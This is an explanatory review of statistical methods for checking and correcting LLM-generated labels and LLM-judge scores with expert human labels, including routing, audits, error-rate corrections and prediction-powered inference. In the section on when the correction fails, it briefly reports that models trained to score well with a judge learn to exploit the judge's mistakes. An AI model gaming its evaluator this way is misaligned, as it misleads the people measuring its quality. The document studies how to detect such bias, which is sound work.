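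When a cheap judge isn't confident enough, Jung and colleagues pass the pair to a stronger one. If the strongest is also unsure, the pair stays undecided. A team could send the undecided pairs to experts instead, so the amount of expert labelling would depend on how many there are. At the 90% target, the judges decided only 55.7% of the TL;DR pairs, which in a pool of 10,000 would leave more than 4,400 for experts. Current judges are much better than the GPT-4 of that study and would probably leave fewer. On a set of chatbot conversations, people agreed with one another less often about the undecided pairs (82%) than about the others (90%), so some undecided pairs may have no clear answer.

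The guarantee covers the average over the accepted labels, so up to 10% of them can still disagree with people. Obtaining it also uses up human labels. If the team in the running example spent its 500 expert labels on a random sample to set a threshold, about 450 would fall on confident items, and the model would have mislabelled about 9 of those. The team could then be 90% sure that no more than about 3.1% of the confident labels were wrong, but it would have no expert labels left for the doubtful items outside the sample.

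### Letting human labels guide the model

A model's doubt about an item is only a proxy for whether a human label would improve the trained model. Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, try to predict that improvement directly. They collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 preference pairs and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to build a model that predicts how well any mixture will work, then used its predictions to choose which pairs should get human labels. The chosen mixture produced a better reward model than human labels alone or model labels alone. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns were among those that benefited from human labels. However, a team has to pay for thousands of human labels before it can build the predictor, unless one trained on other data works just as well.

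*Skywork-Reward-V2* reverses the usual order of routing. People verify a gold set first, and the reward model's mistakes on it determine which other pairs language models should label. If the reward model gives the verified answer a probability p of being preferred, the number of similar pairs that the pipeline retrieves is

- 8, if p is 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

The method retrieves eight similar pairs for each verified pair that the reward model gets wrong, and one for a pair that the reward model gets right with a probability of 0.9. Several language models then vote on a label for each retrieved pair, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, so one human label can influence many model labels.

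The researchers tested parts of this in the first of their eight rounds. Filtering new data with language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar verified examples added another 0.9 points. That improvement was substantial and took almost no extra human work, but it gave less than half the benefit of human filtering.

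The improvement also depended on what annotators could consult. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and the sets alone could account for a difference of up to 0.6 points, so only the 3.2-point gain is clearly large. That gain fits the fact-checking result that raters do better with access to evidence.

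### Who decides, and on what grounds

The methods differ in what they treat as a sign that a model label needs replacing, and in who or what replaces it:

| Study | What decides who labels | Who labels the doubtful items |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | Whether a reward model contradicts the label | People, through existing labels that a reward model had edited |
| Jain and colleagues | Agreement among up to 50 AI verdicts | Crowdworkers |
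| Xu, Parmar and colleagues | Agreement among 8 answers, and distance from verified problems | GPT-5, with the correct answers |
| Jung and colleagues | Confidence, with a threshold set on human labels | A stronger judge, then nobody |
| Miranda and colleagues | Predicted effect on the reward model | People |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Similarity to verified pairs that the reward model finds hard | Language models, guided by verified examples |

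None of these studies sent its doubtful items to qualified experts and measured how often the experts were right. The closest is the fact-checking study, in which majority verdicts from crowdworkers were right on 71% of the doubtful sentences without help and 85% with evidence. If experts were right on only 85% of the 1,000 doubtful items in the invented pool, relabelling them all would leave 150 errors in that group and 330 in the whole pool, as many as if infallible experts had checked half of the group.

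## The view that human labels should audit model labels

Routing uncertain examples to experts can improve a dataset without revealing how good it is, because the labels the model is confident about usually go unchecked. Supporters of auditing would instead have experts label a random sample as a gold set. Once a team knows the model's error rate, it can use the model labels as they are, limit them to low-stakes prompts or reject them.

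The case for auditing is strongest when the dataset is large, because the precision of a random audit depends on how many items the experts check and hardly at all on the size of the pool. At $7.50 a judgement, 500 expert labels cost $3,750 whether the model labelled 10,000 items or 10 million. The team can also reuse these labels to test a new LLM judge, which costs a few dollars and takes no expert time.

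### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the team has experts label 500 random items and they find 24 errors, the expected number. The results also give a rough error rate for each group:

| Group | Labels checked | Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 450 | 9 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.8% |
| Doubtful | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Whole pool | 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 3.2% to 7.0% |

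The pool could therefore contain about 320 to 700 errors. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many labels, but the rough figures are enough for some decisions. For example, a team that can tolerate a 4% error rate could train on the confident labels and leave out the doubtful ones.

Experts must check many more labels to rule out rare errors. If they check 300 random labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 300 are correct (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n random labels rules out error rates above 3/n with about 95% confidence, so ruling out an error that affects one label in 1,000 would take about 3,000 labels.

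If the team knows where serious errors are likely, it can use a stratified audit, which takes a separate random sample from each group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 items are about drug doses. An ordinary random audit of 500 items would include about 10 of them, and if those 10 were all correct, up to 26% of the dose labels could still be wrong. If the team instead used 150 of its 500 labels on dose items and found no errors, at most about 2% of the dose labels, or four, could be wrong. It would then have to weight each group's error rate by the group's size to estimate the error rate of the whole pool.

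In an audit, the experts' mistakes also count against the model. If the experts got 2% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of the model, they would disagree with it on about 6.6% of items rather than 4.8%. As the model improves, expert mistakes make up a larger share of the measured error.

### Two kinds of mistake

A single agreement figure doesn't show which way a judge's errors go. Suppose experts would mark 800 of 1,000 answers correct. Three LLM judges could each agree with them on 900 answers and still report very different scores:

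| Judge's errors | Correct answers it accepts | Incorrect answers it rejects | Score it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 100 bad answers | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Accepts 50 bad answers, rejects 50 good ones | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Rejects 100 good answers | 87.5% | 100% | 70% |

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. A team can estimate both from a gold set and use them to correct the judge's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

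Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. The judge accepts an answer either because it is correct and the judge recognises it, or because it is incorrect and the judge misses the mistake. The share that it accepts is therefore

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 might mark 60% of a model's answers correct. The corrected figure is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The same judge would give a score of 84% to a model that is right 90% of the time. Because it overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, it shrinks the real difference between them from 40 points to 24.

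Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, because it allowed for chance but not for the judge's mistakes. The interval around the corrected score contained the true score about 95% of the time.

### When the judge is too weak to correct

The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. The closer a judge is to guessing, the more the correction magnifies any error in the estimates. The table shows the 95% margin when half of a model's answers are correct, the judge has graded a very large number of them, and experts have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones:

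| Sensitivity and specificity | Correction divides by | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | ±5 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | ±9 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | ±16 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | ±34 points |

With 200 expert labels on a random sample and no judge, the margin would be ±7 points, so a judge with 80% sensitivity and specificity makes the estimate worse. A condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that the judge helps only if both rates are above about 85%, even when the model is right half the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, both rates have to be about 96%.

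The judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, fell short of this standard. None of the seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six chatbots' win rates, but left 95% intervals between 18 and 27 points wide. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the standard on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

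Unlike PPI, this correction still works when the new answers are better or worse on average than those in the gold set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A team could then use a gold set from last month's model to correct the scores for this month's model. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity may change just when the team needs this advantage, because a better model may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often.

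A small gold set also makes the judge's error rates uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates these rates and the model's failure rate together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. It restricts the judge's rates to a plausible range. For example, if the judge catches 16 of the 20 failures in the gold set, the default range for the share it catches overall is about 67% to 87%.

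The restriction makes the estimate steadier but can bias it if the true rate lies outside the range. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, including a version of PPI. That reduction is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more expert labels. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately at different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same gold set both to choose the range and to fit the estimate.

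### Certifying a whole dataset

An audit can also determine how many model labels a team has to replace. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, combine auditing with routing in four steps:

1. A model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible cut-off, the team uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors it would leave by keeping all the model labels up to that level of uncertainty. It expresses this limit as a share of the whole dataset.
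4. The team finds the lowest cut-off at which the limit is above its target, and experts label every item at or above that cut-off.

With 95% limits, there is at least a 95% chance that the finished dataset meets the target, assuming the experts are right. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, although experts then have to label more items. The guarantee covers the whole dataset, whereas the one from Jung and colleagues covers only the comparisons that the judge decides.

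Keeping more model labels can only add errors, so there is a lowest cut-off at which the true error rate exceeds the target. The procedure can fail only by passing that cut-off, which requires the upper limit there to be too low. The chance of that is at most 5%, so the team can try thousands of cut-offs without making its limits any stricter.

In the running example, suppose the team wants an error rate of at most 5%. Its random sample of 500 contains 9 errors in confident labels, or 1.8% of the sample, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.8% if the team keeps only those labels. Keeping the doubtful labels too would raise the limit to about 6.4%, so experts have to label all 1,000 doubtful items. Including the sample, that takes about 1,450 labels, nearly three times the team's budget. The pool's error rate was 4.8%, which already met the target, but a sample of 500 was too small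 to show this.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, also with a 5% target. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its own confidence, while an older image model labelled ImageNet, a set of photographs. For comparison, they sent every item with an uncertainty of at least 10% to experts:

| Task | Error with model labels only | Expert labels saved | Expert labels saved with the 10% rule | Error with the 10% rule |
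|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 14% | 18% | 3.0% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 63% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 50% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 60% | 3.2% |

The fixed rule saved at least as much on every task, but it missed the 5% target on two of them, and a team that hadn't audited its labels would not have known which two.

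The savings depended heavily on how well the uncertainty scores identified errors. The models had similar error rates on misinformation and photographs, but the method saved more than three times as many labels on the photographs. On political bias, choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving from 14% to 42%, though training the system that chose between them required additional expert labels. Newer models make fewer mistakes and would probably save more labels.

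### Whether a model can replace an annotator

On some tasks there is no agreed answer to audit against, only several people who partly disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether the model fits in with the group as well as a person does. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
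2. For each item, check whether the model or the omitted annotator agrees more with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Test whether the model's share of favourable items is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

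The margin is 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. Suppose a model matches the other doctors' labels better than one doctor does on 12 of 100 items, the doctor matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. The model does at least as well as the doctor on 82% of items, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 88%. With a 20-point margin, the model wins this comparison (p ≈ 0.006), although it agreed with the other doctors less often. With a 10-point margin, it doesn't (p ≈ 0.23). For labels on drug doses, a team would probably want the smaller margin.

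Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. But a pass on a whole dataset can hide weaknesses. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement beyond chance. By default, this replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For instance, if agreement among people is 0.60, the mixed group's agreement has to be convincingly above 0.56.

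About 100 items were often enough. Across 201 model-dataset pairings, the model passed in 35% with a standard prompt and in 47% with whichever prompt worked best. Omar and colleagues also tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on one dataset that had reference answers. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

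The test is much less useful when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. For much preference data, a pass would therefore show only that the model's labels are no noisier than the human ones.

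### Wrong conclusions from unaudited labels

Errors in model labels can make two equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose 80% of answers are safe in both the old and the new version of a model. A judge model rates 95% of the safe answers from each version as safe, but it also rates 10% of the old version's unsafe answers and 30% of the new version's as safe, because the new ones are more politely worded. Overall, it would rate 78% of the old answers and 82% of the new ones as safe. With 10,000 answers from each version, this false four-point improvement would be statistically significant, and grading more answers with the same judge would only increase confidence in it.

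*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how easily this kind of mistake can happen when researchers use language models to label texts for traits such as politeness, hate speech and political stance. A wrong conclusion could mean finding an effect that doesn't exist, missing a real one or getting its direction backwards. With a free choice of model and prompt, researchers could have reached a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases and a correct one in 98.9%. With only the top models, the figures were 66.5% and 95.1%.

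These percentages are the share of cases in which at least one combination of model and prompt would have misled the researchers, not the chance that a careful researcher goes wrong. They show how much can depend on the choice of model and prompt, which may seem unimportant. Without human labels, a researcher has little basis for telling which combinations are misleading.

Even the examples in a judge's prompt can change its verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small Llama model judge answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers the same and changed only the four worked examples in the prompt, each of which ended in a yes or no verdict. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, with another language model settling their disagreements. On one of the datasets, the results included these:

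| Verdicts in the examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than people did on one dataset and 19.5 points more on the other. Mostly "no" examples caused no matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so the "yes" examples reinforced this tendency while the "no" examples worked against it. The evidence is limited to one small judge and one set of mostly "yes" examples, which also covered a different mix of question types.

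Under the balanced prompt, the judge's acceptance rate was within a point of the human one only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The judge was wrong on 82 of the 200 answers, compared with 73 under the mostly "yes" prompt. Its sensitivity was 63% and its specificity 54%, so correcting its acceptance rate would mean dividing by just 0.17. A team that found these figures in an audit would do better to reject the judge than to correct its acceptance rate.

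## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

After an audit, a team can estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, from either 500 random expert labels or thousands of model labels. The expert labels give an estimate that is right on average but imprecise. Using the model labels reduces the random error, but the model's mistakes may bias the result. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines both sets of labels into an estimate that is still right on average and usually more precise than one from the expert labels alone.

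### Adding back the average error

Suppose each label in the invented pool marks an answer as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0). Experts label n = 500 answers chosen at random, so the other N = 9,500 have only a model label. With Y for a human label and f for a model label, the PPI estimate is

average of f on the N items + average of (Y − f) on the n items

Say the model accepts 53% of the 9,500 answers. On the 500 with human labels, it makes the expected 24 errors, accepting 20 bad answers and rejecting 4 good ones. That is a net 16 too many accepted, or 3.2% of the 500, so the estimated share of good answers is 53 − 3.2 = 49.8%.

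This works however biased the model is. The experts' items are a random sample, so the model's average label is the same in both groups apart from chance. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]

Even a model that accepted every answer would not distort the estimated average. The first step would give 100%, but if the experts accepted 250 of the 500 answers they labelled, the average difference would be −50 points and the estimate would be 50%, the same as the experts' own figure.

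The variance of the estimate is var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n. The first part is small because N is large. The second part is small if the model is usually right, since Y − f is then zero for most items. In the example the experts and the model agree on 476 of the 500 answers, and the results are:

| Labels used | Share acceptable | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 model labels | 53.0% | ±1.0 points |
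| 500 expert labels | 50.0% | ±4.4 points |
| Both, with PPI | 49.8% | ±2.1 points |

The margin in the first row ignores the model's mistakes.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), but the formula for an average is much older. They note that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator, which is closely related to the regression estimators that use easily collected information about a whole population to make a small survey more precise. Statisticians call the design two-phase sampling. For example, a forester might estimate the timber on many plots by eye, measure a few of them, and use those measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. The 2023 paper extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions.

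### Weighting the model labels

Adding a poor model's labels in full can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y on the n items + λ × (average of f on the N items − average of f on the n items)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The part in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight only affects its variance, which is

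σ²/n + λ² × var(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × cov(Y, f)/n

Here σ² is the variance of the human labels, and the covariance cov(Y, f) measures how much human and model labels rise and fall together. The first term is the variance of the experts' average. The second is the noise the model labels add, and the third is the noise they cancel. If the 500 items happen to be unusually good, the model will probably have accepted more of them too, and the formula adjusts for that.

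The variance is lowest when

λ = cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × var(f))

Putting this weight back into the formula gives

best variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. Dividing n by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size, the number of random human labels that would be equally precise without a model. For n = 500 and N = 9,500, if human and model labels vary equally:

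| Correlation (ρ) | Best λ | Effective sample size, λ = 1 | Effective sample size, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 244 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 344 | 547 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 766 | 935 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 1,979 | 2,169 |

At a correlation of 0.3, using ordinary PPI is equivalent to losing 156 of the 500 expert labels, while using PPI++ is equivalent to gaining 47. The weight matters much less for a good model. In the invented pool, where the correlation is about 0.91, both versions give a margin of about 2.1 points.

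A team doesn't know the best weight in advance, so it estimates λ from the labelled items. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in large samples the result is never less precise than human labels alone. They also tested it by estimating the rate of deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images of 1,596 places. When most of the places had human labels, ordinary PPI was less precise than those labels alone, but PPI++ was more precise than either. On 1.36 million galaxy images, where the classifier was very accurate, the two versions of PPI were almost equally precise, and both were far more precise than human labels alone.

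### Which kind of agreement saves labels

The judge's average error doesn't appear in the variance formula. If a judge scores every answer exactly two points too low, its scores still have a correlation of 1 with human scores, and PPI corrects the two-point error. How much PPI reduces the number of expert labels needed depends on whether the judge and the experts rank the same examples high and low.

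A model judge can match the human average and still add little to the expert labels. The small Llama judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested with balanced examples had a correlation of only about 0.17 with human judgments, so combining it with 500 expert labels would be about as informative as having 514 expert labels.

When a team wants to know which of two models is better, the relevant correlation is between differences in score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that if both models answer the same prompts, the share of human labels saved is about

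(correlation between the human score difference and the automatic score difference)²

A judge's scores can correlate well with experts' scores and still save almost no expert labelling when comparing two models. This happens when the judge gives both models low scores on hard questions, where experts also find more mistakes, but can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better. Gao and colleagues therefore propose choosing between automatic metrics by the squared correlation between the metric's score differences and the experts' score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A metric that consistently ranks answers in the wrong order would also do well, because PPI++ can give it a negative weight.

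### PPI against the sensitivity-specificity correction

PPI++ avoids the main weakness of the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which becomes very imprecise when the judge is poor. With 200 expert labels, half of them "acceptable", and a very large number of model labels, the 95% margins are:

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity-specificity correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
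| 90% | ±5.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| 80% | ±9.2 points | ±5.5 points |
| 70% | ±15.9 points | ±6.4 points |
| 60% | ±33.9 points | ±6.8 points |

In every row, PPI++ improves on the ±6.9 points from the expert labels alone. The older correction often doesn't, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's error rates. PPI++ starts from the labels' direct estimate of the share of acceptable answers, which the older correction ignores.

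Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no labels in large samples, even ordinary PPI is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any unbiased method can be with the same labels.

They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using three matches between Claude Opus 4 and another model. They kept a random 10% of the human votes in each match, or 41 to 49 votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge every pair of answers. Over 1,000 random draws, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate looked like this:

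| Method | Average width | How often it contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the match and judge |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

PPI++ clearly beats the older correction here, but the model judges were hardly worth using. With 41 to 49 human votes and no judge, an ordinary 90% interval would be about 23 to 26 points wide. Based on the error rates that Chen and colleagues report, adding the best judge's labels should have helped about as much as collecting 24% more human votes, and adding the worst judge's labels about as much as collecting 2% more.

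For scores on a scale, a single weight λ may be too crude. If answers that a judge scores 1, 2 and 3 get average human scores of 1, 2 and 9, no single λ can convert one scale to the other. Chen and colleagues simulated cases like this and got narrower intervals by estimating the average human score separately for each judge score. PPI++ remained valid but didn't use all the information in the judge's scores.

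### Separate corrections for separate groups

A judge may be reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a judge that can easily check an answer about the capital of France but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger. A single weight for all the judge's labels has to be a compromise between the two kinds of question.

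Fisch and colleagues collect expert labels as a stratified audit does, then calculate a separate PPI++ estimate, with its own λ, for each group and average the estimates, weighted by group size. They prove that when the quantity being estimated is an average, this method is at least as precise as ordinary PPI++ in large samples.

The invented pool already has two suitable groups, the 9,000 confident items and the 1,000 doubtful ones. For simplicity, suppose half the answers in each group are acceptable and the model errs equally often in both directions. The correlation is then 0.96 in the confident group and 0.40 in the doubtful one.

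| Use of the 500 expert labels | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, one weight | 2,240 | ±2.1 points |
| 450 confident and 50 doubtful, separate weights | 2,540 | ±1.9 points |
| 367 confident and 133 doubtful, separate weights | 3,120 | ±1.8 points |

The split in the last row allocates expert labels to each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the spread of the error that remains after the correction. That spread is about three times as large for doubtful items as for the others, so each doubtful item is about three times as likely to go to an expert. The estimate stays unbiased because the team chooses items at random within each group and weights the groups by their true sizes. The team has to guess the spreads, for instance from an earlier audit, and a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

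### From a target precision to a number of labels

A team planning an audit has to work in the opposite direction, from the precision it needs to the number of labels it should buy. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve the variance formula for n. If S is the largest standard error the team can accept, it needs

n = [σ² − S²N + √((σ² − S²N)² + 4S²Nσ²(1 − ρ²))] / (2S²)

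When N is much larger than n, the number of human labels needed is about (1 − ρ²)σ²/S², where σ²/S² is the number needed without a model. A squared correlation of 0.5 therefore roughly halves the number of human labels.

For a 95% margin of 3 points, S is 0.03/1.96, or about 0.0153. With a share near 50% and 9,500 items that only a model has labelled, the team needs about:

| Correlation | Human labels needed |
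|---|---|
| 0 | 1,067 |
| 0.3 | 980 |
| 0.7 | 575 |
| 0.9 | 223 |

To detect a difference instead of estimating a share, the team divides the smallest difference it cares about by 2.8 to get S. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

The correlation is the hard part to estimate, since a team can't measure it without some human labels. The team can estimate it from a pilot sample or from the results of a similar judge. For yes-or-no labels, the team can also calculate it from the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of positive cases.

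Chen and colleagues applied the formula to three medical datasets, with these results among others:

| Quantity | Squared correlation | Labels without a model | Labels with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in share of two cell types, weak model | 0.14 | 785 | 740 |
| Difference in share of two cell types, strong model | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

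The strong cell model saved fewer labels than expected from its correlation because the plan included only 500 cells without human labels. The melanoma result is more worrying for anyone measuring rare failures. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the model saved only 38 labels out of 1,334, even though it ranked a random melanoma image above a random harmless one 83% of the time.

The same thing would happen with a judge that looks for harmful answers. Take one with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 500 expert labels in a pool of 10,000:

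| Share of answers that are harmful | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1,276 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 795 |
| 2% | 0.35 | 566 |

When only 2% of answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags 1.8% of all answers and wrongly flags another 9.8%. Most flags are then false alarms, so a flag is weak evidence of what an expert would decide. PPI is therefore unlikely to help much in estimating how often a model does something rare and dangerous, unless the judge has a very low rate of false alarms.

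### Correcting labels one at a time

Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who use language models to label texts. It first predicts the human label for every item, using the model's label and any other useful features. It then calculates

corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / π

where π is the item's inclusion probability. Items without a human label keep the predicted one.

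If experts label 500 of 10,000 items at random, π is 0.05, so each expert label represents 20 items. If the method uses the model's label as its prediction, an answer that the model accepts and the expert rejects gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. That makes no sense as a label for one answer, but the 10,000 corrected labels average 49.8%, the same as the PPI estimate. A researcher can use them directly in a regression, for example to test whether long conversations lead to more unacceptable answers. The method also allows π to differ between items, which matters when a team chooses items by uncertainty.

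Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chose PPI over design-based supervised learning for a software package. One reason Arawjo gives is that design-based supervised learning performs inconsistently, and nobody has yet explained why. PPI is also easier to build into familiar statistical tests.

### When the correction goes wrong

PPI makes no assumptions about the quality of the judge, but it depends heavily on how the team collects the human labels.

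For prediction-powered inference (PPI), experts have to label a random sample, or a random sample from each group. If they pick the answers that look most interesting, the average difference between human and model labels describes only those answers, but PPI would still apply it to all the others.

The human-labelled items must also come from the same population as the rest. A gold set of short factual questions can't correct a judge's scores on long medical conversations. The same problem arises when the chatbot changes. Fisch and colleagues warn that judges can become much more biased when developers train a model to score well with them, because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A correction estimated before that training would then be too small, so the team needs new human labels afterwards.

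The human labels have to be sound because PPI estimates the average label that these experts would give to every item. If they overlook a dosing error in 4% of answers, the estimate will be 4 points too high, and adding more model labels will narrow the margin of error but not correct the estimate. Random disagreement between experts is less harmful because it makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

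The last danger, and the easiest to overlook, is using the correction data to improve the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. Suppose the team looks at the 24 errors in its gold set and rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge gets all 500 items right. The average difference is now zero, so PPI makes no correction, although the judge may still make many mistakes on the other 9,500 items. Arawjo counts it as a violation even to look informally at the disagreements and then change the prompt.

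The simplest solution is to tune the judge on a separate set of human labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes an alternative for when labels are too scarce for that, which uses the same labels both to train the model and to measure its errors. The team divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and measures its errors on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then combines the results. In the paper's experiments, this was consistently more precise than setting aside some of the labels only for training.

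### A judge that rewards length

Arawjo's evalstats, a free software package, applies PPI to the usual tests for comparing systems. One of its worked examples uses synthetic data, so the right answer is known. In it, a student has built a tool for practising job interviews and thinks its written feedback is too long. The student adds two dozen style rules to the prompt, runs the old and new prompts on 60 practice sessions, and has an LLM judge score all the feedback out of 25. The true improvement is 1.5 points, but the new feedback is also shorter, and the judge gives extra points for length.

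The student then picks 15 sessions at random and scores both versions of the feedback without knowing which is which. PPI uses these scores to correct the judge's:

| Method | Advantage of the new prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −0.08 points | −1.15 to 0.98 |
| Judge corrected with PPI | +1.43 points | 0.53 to 2.32 |

The student could correct the comparison without suspecting that length was the problem, because the human scores on the 15 sessions favoured the new prompt by more than the judge's scores did. The usual check on the judge would have missed the bias, since the judge's scores agreed closely with the student's (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). That agreement mostly reflects large differences in quality between pieces of feedback, so a bias of a point or so between the prompts barely lowers it.

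These figures come from one set of random data. Over 60 such sets, the advantage averaged 0.24 points using the judge alone and 1.46 points after correction. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the sets, so 15 sessions were probably too few in many of the others.

In Arawjo's wider simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures. The ratings of a judge that agrees this closely with people have little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

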